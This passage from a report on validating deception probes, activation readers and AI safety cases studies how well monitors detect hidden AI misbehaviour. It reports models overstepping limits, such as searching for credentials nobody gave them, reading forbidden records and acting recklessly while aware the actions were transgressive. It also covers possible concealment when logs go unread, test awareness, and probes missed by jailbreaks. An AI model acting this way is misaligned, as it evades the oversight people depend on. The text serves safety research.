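gain = (score with the right evidence − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)

For example, if a judge scored 60% with shuffled evidence and 65% with the right evidence, it gained 5 of the 40 points it could have gained, or 12.5%. Reporting only the 65% would make the evidence look much more useful than it was.

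| Task and evidence | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Reject close false accounts, judge model reads the explanation | 12% | about 25% |
| Reject close false accounts, reconstructor compares the explanation with the exact wording | about 18% | at most 28% |
| The same, after paraphrasing the true account | no significant gain | no significant gain |

A judge that read the transcript gained between 92% and 100% on the same accounts, so the task was possible. Qwen's explanations also did well on the easier task of identifying which conversation an account described, where monitors that used the explanation, or the activation through the reconstructor, gained 58% to 74%.

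Suppose a user wants help with a resignation letter that gives four weeks' notice. An explanation that mentions a formal letter to an employer is enough to distinguish this conversation from others about recipes and homework, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the notice period was four weeks or two. Autoencoder training rewards text that helps to rebuild the activation, and getting the general theme right can do much of that.

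Paraphrasing the accounts eliminated the reconstructor's small gain. This suggests that some of the gain came from matching words rather than detecting what was true, which matters for anyone who scores readers automatically.

Denamganaï also checked whether the two halves of the autoencoder had developed a private code, as in the proof. If they had, a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser should reconstruct less accurately from its text. For Qwen, an outside reconstructor did no worse. Gemma's own reconstructor did better than the outside one, so there was some private code. But both autoencoders failed to separate close accounts, more likely because training didn't require it than because of a private code.

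Other methods of reading the model's activations didn't solve the problem. The judge gained 19% from an Activation Oracle's answers and at most 7% from the logit lens. The oracle was at a disadvantage because it is designed for specific questions, and Denamganaï asked it one general question without showing it the candidate accounts. An auditor who asked about the notice period might have got a better answer, but would have had to know that the notice period mattered.

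The monitored models are small, and the experiment tests descriptions of single activations. Anthropic looks for themes that recur across many descriptions, which should remove some random errors, but not an error that the reader makes every time. Denamganaï cites another evaluation in which nearly every description included at least one claim that the context contradicted. Its researchers therefore had little confidence in the claims they couldn't check.

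### Truths that the transcript doesn't contain

A defender of activation readers could fairly object that nobody needs one to find out what a conversation said. The model computes its activations from the transcript, and the reader writes its text from those activations, so the text can't add information about any fact the transcript already settles. A reader might still save time or flag something a monitor missed in a long session, but its special value would be in providing information about the model's own processing.

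Denamganaï tested one such fact with another planted hint. The model answered multiple-choice questions without writing a chain of thought, and the monitor had to decide whether a hint in the prompt had caused the answer. The monitor's decision was checked against a second run without the hint. For both models, a linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the autoencoders' explanations never mentioned the hint. Monitors recovered little of this information from those explanations or from the text of the other two readers.

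Denamganaï obtained that result after removing a shortcut. When the model gives a wrong answer, a judge that knows the right one can guess that a hint was responsible without using the reader's text. Unless this shortcut is removed, the reader could get credit for what the judge already knew. EleutherAI's judges had used the same kind of knowledge to detect false claims of ignorance about trivia.

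The probe had an advantage because its training data labelled the exact fact in question, while the readers had to mention it unprompted. But the main attraction of readers is that they might reveal things developers didn't think to label. In this test, the readers omitted the fact even though the information was present.

The coding agent's developer could run the same check with the planted remark that nobody will read the logs. Rerunning a session several times without the remark would show whether the remark had made an omission more likely. The developer could then give a judge the reader's descriptions from sessions with omissions, and measure how much better it identifies the sessions where the remark mattered than it does with shuffled descriptions. If the judge does little or no better with the real descriptions, the fact that the reader's text doesn't mention concealment is no evidence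 that the agent wasn't concealing something.

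## Evidence from deployment, and what safety cases and laws ask for

Planted hints and model organisms show how well a metric works on cases that somebody designed. A safety case covers real use, so developers also want evidence from deployment. That evidence is much better at revealing false alarms than missed cases.

### What field use can count

Reviewers can read the session behind every alarm a monitor raises in a month, or behind a random sample of them, and decide whether each alarm was right. The developer then learns the false positive rate on that month's traffic. The developer can measure this rate before relying on the monitor by running a shadow deployment, in which the monitor scores real traffic but nobody acts on the scores.

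Misses are harder to count, because random checks of unflagged sessions rarely turn up a real case. The developer can plant cases in the traffic, but this measures recall only on the kinds of deception it thought to plant. It can also check whether the monitor flagged incidents that were later discovered in other ways. Those cases are real, but the best-hidden ones may never be discovered.

Another option is to estimate the total number of deceptions by comparing two monitors, as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose a probe finds 40 confirmed deceptions in a month, a text monitor finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The probe caught 20 of the text monitor's 50, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of all deceptions, there were about 100, and both monitors missed about 30. This assumes that the two monitors' misses are unrelated. If both tend to miss the same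 well-hidden cases, the real number is higher, possibly much higher.

### Anthropic's classifiers on live traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives unusually detailed production figures for a system meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores.

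Anthropic ran this system as a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or about one in 110 of the escalated queries. The paper doesn't report how many flagged queries were harmful, so the false positive rate is unknown. It was at most about 0.05%, which is what it would be if every flag was wrong.

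The paper compares this with 0.38% for the first version of the classifiers, but the two figures measure different things. *Constitutional Classifiers* reported 0.38% as the increase in refusals on 5,000 sampled conversations, which is only 19 more refusals. The newer paper gives a closer comparison in its refusal rates on production queries, which were 0.073% for a last-generation system and 0.036% for a two-stage system without a probe. The version with the probe needed about an eighth of the computation of the two-stage system but refused slightly more queries.

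To estimate misses, Anthropic had people attack the system. They made about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. That is 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, the lowest rate of any system in the paper. The two-stage system's rate was 0.0088.

One vulnerability is too few to support a ranking. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average. If attempts are independent, a system no better than the two-stage one would still show one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the last-generation system's rate, the chance of seeing one or none is about 12%. The measured rate also depends on who is attacking. No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that fully defeated the two-stage system, but experts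 outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Google DeepMind's probes

The work by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. Their published error rates come from test sets, not live traffic, although they tried to imitate the changes a deployed probe would face. For example, they trained on harmless traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another. These are the shares of cyberattack requests that each method missed:

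| Kind of attack | Linear probe, averaged over tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests hidden in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that another model disguised as a narrative | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

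A developer who had tested the linear probe only on short requests would have expected it to miss about one attack in seven. The selected probe is much better, but its miss rate still ranges from 2% to 42%. Its recall in deployment therefore depends on which attacks people use, and they can switch once they learn what works. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

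### Internal evidence in system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had "experimented with" interpretability methods when assessing the model's alignment. By June, Anthropic was relying on such methods for a conclusion in the summary of its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The summary states that Mythos 5 sometimes acts recklessly in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive.

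Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the checks behind similar conclusions. Anthropic used an activation reader to look for signs that the model suspected a test during simulated conversations, leaving out scenarios that mentioned testing. About 7.6% of the model's turns showed such awareness, mostly without the model mentioning it in its text. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. As a control, Anthropic ran the reader on 465 real coding sessions from inside the company and found hidden awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%.

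The control makes it unlikely that the reader reports suspicion everywhere. But the coding sessions differed from the tests in subject and stakes, and Anthropic acknowledges in the card that false readings could be more common in high-stakes real use. A better control would use real conversations about the same subjects as the tests. Anthropic also built a probe for test awareness, which agreed only weakly with the reader. Anthropic had more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged, and took its four published examples from those. That is a sensible way to choose examples, but the 7.6% is still based on the reader's text and the model's own statements, without requiring the probe to agree.

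Anthropic next suppressed directions associated with test awareness, to see whether the model behaved worse. For comparison, it also suppressed directions taken from harmless pairs of sentences, such as one in which a train arrives and one in which it leaves. Suppressing the awareness directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse. The comparison directions had smaller or non-significant effects. These experiments used an early version of the model.

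Other experiments in the card give a reason not to rely on a feature's label. In one session the model had searched for credentials that nobody had given it, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. When the researchers strongly amplified that feature, the model searched less, often because it stopped and refused. They think the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. In Roger Grosse's sketch of a safety case, the developer withdraws the model if worrying features fire too often, but a feature like this one could fire because the model is about to refuse.

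In the card, Anthropic also draws a conclusion from features that did not fire. The model had been told not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer to its task. No worrying features were active as it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that this was an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, so the autoencoder could at least detect something relevant in that session. In another case, the activation reader described the model as thinking about a grader, but no matching autoencoder feature was active. Anthropic was inclined to trust the activation reader and suspected that the autoencoder might be too small to have learned the feature. Both judgements are plausible, but a safety case would need a rule, fixed in advance, for when an inactive feature counts as evidence.

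### Why validation expires

Engineers fit a probe to one model's activations, so a new model needs a new probe and new tests. The same model may also need them after more training. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features in Mythos Preview often changed during post-training, the training that follows learning to predict text. A steering result from an early version is therefore weaker evidence about the model that people use.

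Developers can save work by comparing a new model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model isn't more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new concerning alignment properties. This may well be a reasonable argument about risk, but it doesn't show that a probe's error rates measured on an earlier model also apply to Opus 5, and a search for new concerns can miss problems that its tools don't detect.

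A validated metric can also become unreliable while the model stays the same. Users may start sending longer prompts, as in the DeepMind tests. Formatting matters too, because each activation depends on all the text before it, including the markers that show whose turn it is. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a case in which researchers used chat-formatted text to find an autoencoder feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to generalise when the same model read ordinary web text. A developer who changes an agent's system prompt or the format of its tool results should therefore check the probe again. A metric also needs revalidation after developers have used it as a training target.

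A safety case should specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends this for Google DeepMind's published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argued that the model lacked the stealth or the situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its surroundings) to cause severe harm by scheming. The reviewers noted that situational awareness also makes a product more useful, so the company would be working to create an ability that could undermine its case.

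*Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes the broader complaint that alignment researchers rarely treat a safety case as something to maintain throughout a system's life. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight relies on, and design systems to preserve those properties.

### How confident a safety case can be

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* traces much of the recent work on AI safety cases to a 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues. Researchers at AISI then used that paper's building blocks in templates, including ones for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks and that safeguards would control a model that tried to cause harm. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* lists mechanistic evidence and data from real operation as separate categories. A probe's record in production belongs to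 the second category, and it doesn't show how the model produces its behaviour.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated how much confidence each part of an argument needs. They took a fragment of a case about cyber misuse with seven components, all of which had to hold, and aimed for 95% confidence in the whole. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply:

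p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each component, without assuming that the components are independent. To keep the total doubt to 5%, each of the seven can have a doubt of 0.05/7, or about 0.7%, which again means 99.3% confidence. If one of the seven is "the probe detects deception" and the developer is 80% confident of it, confidence in the whole argument can't exceed 80%, even if the other six are certain.

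That 80% is the developer's confidence in a claim about the probe, not the probe's recall. A developer might claim that the probe catches 95% of deceptive sessions but be only 80% confident in that claim, perhaps because the test cases were artificial. Reporting only the 95% would hide most of the developer's doubt.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and harder still for a full safety case. They suggest several different arguments for the same claim might help. If arguments from a probe and a text monitor each gave 90% confidence and failed independently, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. If engineers validated both monitors on the same doubtful labels, the chance could be close to 10%.

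The reviewers of DeepMind's case tried to weigh evidence by asking whether it would be more expected if the claim were true. For a probe that raises no alarm, this comparison is easy to write down. If *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then

weight of no alarm = (1 − f) / (1 − r)

With 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the weight is 0.99/0.05, or about 20, meaning that the absence of an alarm is about 20 times as likely in an honest session as in a deceptive one. If recall on the kind of deception in question is really 50%, the weight falls to about 2. The reviewers who did the exercise on DeepMind's behavioural tests said it made them examine the evidence closely, but that its outputs weren't directly useful.

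A safety case can also fail because its argument is faulty, even if its measurements are good. DeepMind's case assumed that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows systems without any stealth. An agent with similar access might not need stealth either, so a low stealth score wouldn't be enough to rule out severe harm.

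Another risk is that nobody understands the finished case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry about time pressure and AI-written documents that look coherent but reflect no human understanding. They propose that whoever approves a deployment should show that they can explain, reason about, predict from, challenge and revise the case. They also want developers to list their simplifications and argue that each is true enough for the decision. For a deception probe, one simplification might be that a single direction represents deception. They have tried the method on only two scenarios and haven't yet checked whether the proposed tests of understanding work.

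### How much weight internal evidence can bear

People disagree about what internal evidence could justify, even if the tools improve. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* considers a developer whose deception probe fires very suspiciously, although nobody can find anything wrong in what the model has done. The essay predicts that this wouldn't persuade enough people to take a costly step such as withdrawing the model. It argues that convincing evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

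According to the essay, internal methods still have uses. They could help investigators find an input on which the model visibly misbehaves, or support one explanation of an incident over another. Staff who trust the evidence could take precautions that require little effort, and a company could commit in advance to acting on that evidence. The essay also acknowledges that a reading of the model's thoughts might be convincing if it predicted the model's behaviour well.

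Neel Nanda is more concerned that the tools are unreliable. He used to think interpretability could realistically provide highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model could fake its outputs more easily than its internal computation. He now doubts that either internal or behavioural methods will be reliable enough for superintelligence without a breakthrough. Current tools leave part of a model's computation unexplained, and a search that finds no deception may have missed it. He would use interpretability as one of several safeguards, because its errors may differ from those of other methods.

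Lee and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that interpretability could itself be a form of evaluation, because two models can give the same answers through very different mechanisms, one sound and one brittle. They want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In one example, a single neuron causes a model to translate "the doctor" into Spanish as masculine. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, the data can't show whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men. Researchers would need new cases to find out, and only a response to doctors would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Lee and colleagues concede that many current mechanistic explanations fall short of their standards.

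Part of the disagreement arises because Redwood Research asks what evidence would show that a model is unsafe, whereas a safety case usually tries to show that it is safe. Good behaviour is weak evidence of safety if the model can recognise a test, which is a good reason to look at its internals. But inactive features are also weak evidence until someone has shown that they would activate if the model were deceptive. The most promising common ground is prediction, because an internal metric that correctly predicts, on new cases, misbehaviour that people can then observe would meet one of Lee and colleagues' standards and answer much of Redwood's objection. Researchers haven't yet shown that a metric can do this for the serious, well-hidden deception that safety cases most need to rule out.

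### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require developers to validate their monitoring metrics, and it sets no test that a metric must pass and no limit on its error rates. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer who made strong claims for an untested probe might have trouble relying on that exception.

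New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). None of these duties specifies how to validate an internal metric. Whether an Illinois auditor asks about a probe's error rates will probably depend on what the developer has promised in its own framework.

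The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring this kind of validation. Signatories agree to run model evaluations with internal validity (the result isn't an artefact of the test), external validity (it carries over to other settings) and reproducibility. They also agree to test whether their safeguards work as planned and whether someone could get around them, which should cover a probe used as a safeguard. But the Code doesn't require a randomised control or a comparison with a simple baseline. Signatories must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for releasing a model would no longer hold. A developer could use that statement to record when a probe's validation expires.

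### What outside evaluators can see

The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worked mostly from published documents, though DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the case had influenced the decision to release Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Customers also lack information they could use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. The company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but frontier developers don't currently provide these to customers.

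Some evaluators now get much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI described agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

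How thoroughly an evaluator can check a claim that rests on a probe depends heavily on what they can access. An evaluator with the stored activations and the labels could test the probe on new cases, refit it on shuffled labels and recalculate the threshold, which is how Cooney and colleagues found an overstated recall figure. An evaluator who sees only transcripts and final scores can check the developer's arithmetic and try a text monitor as a baseline, but can't rerun the probe.
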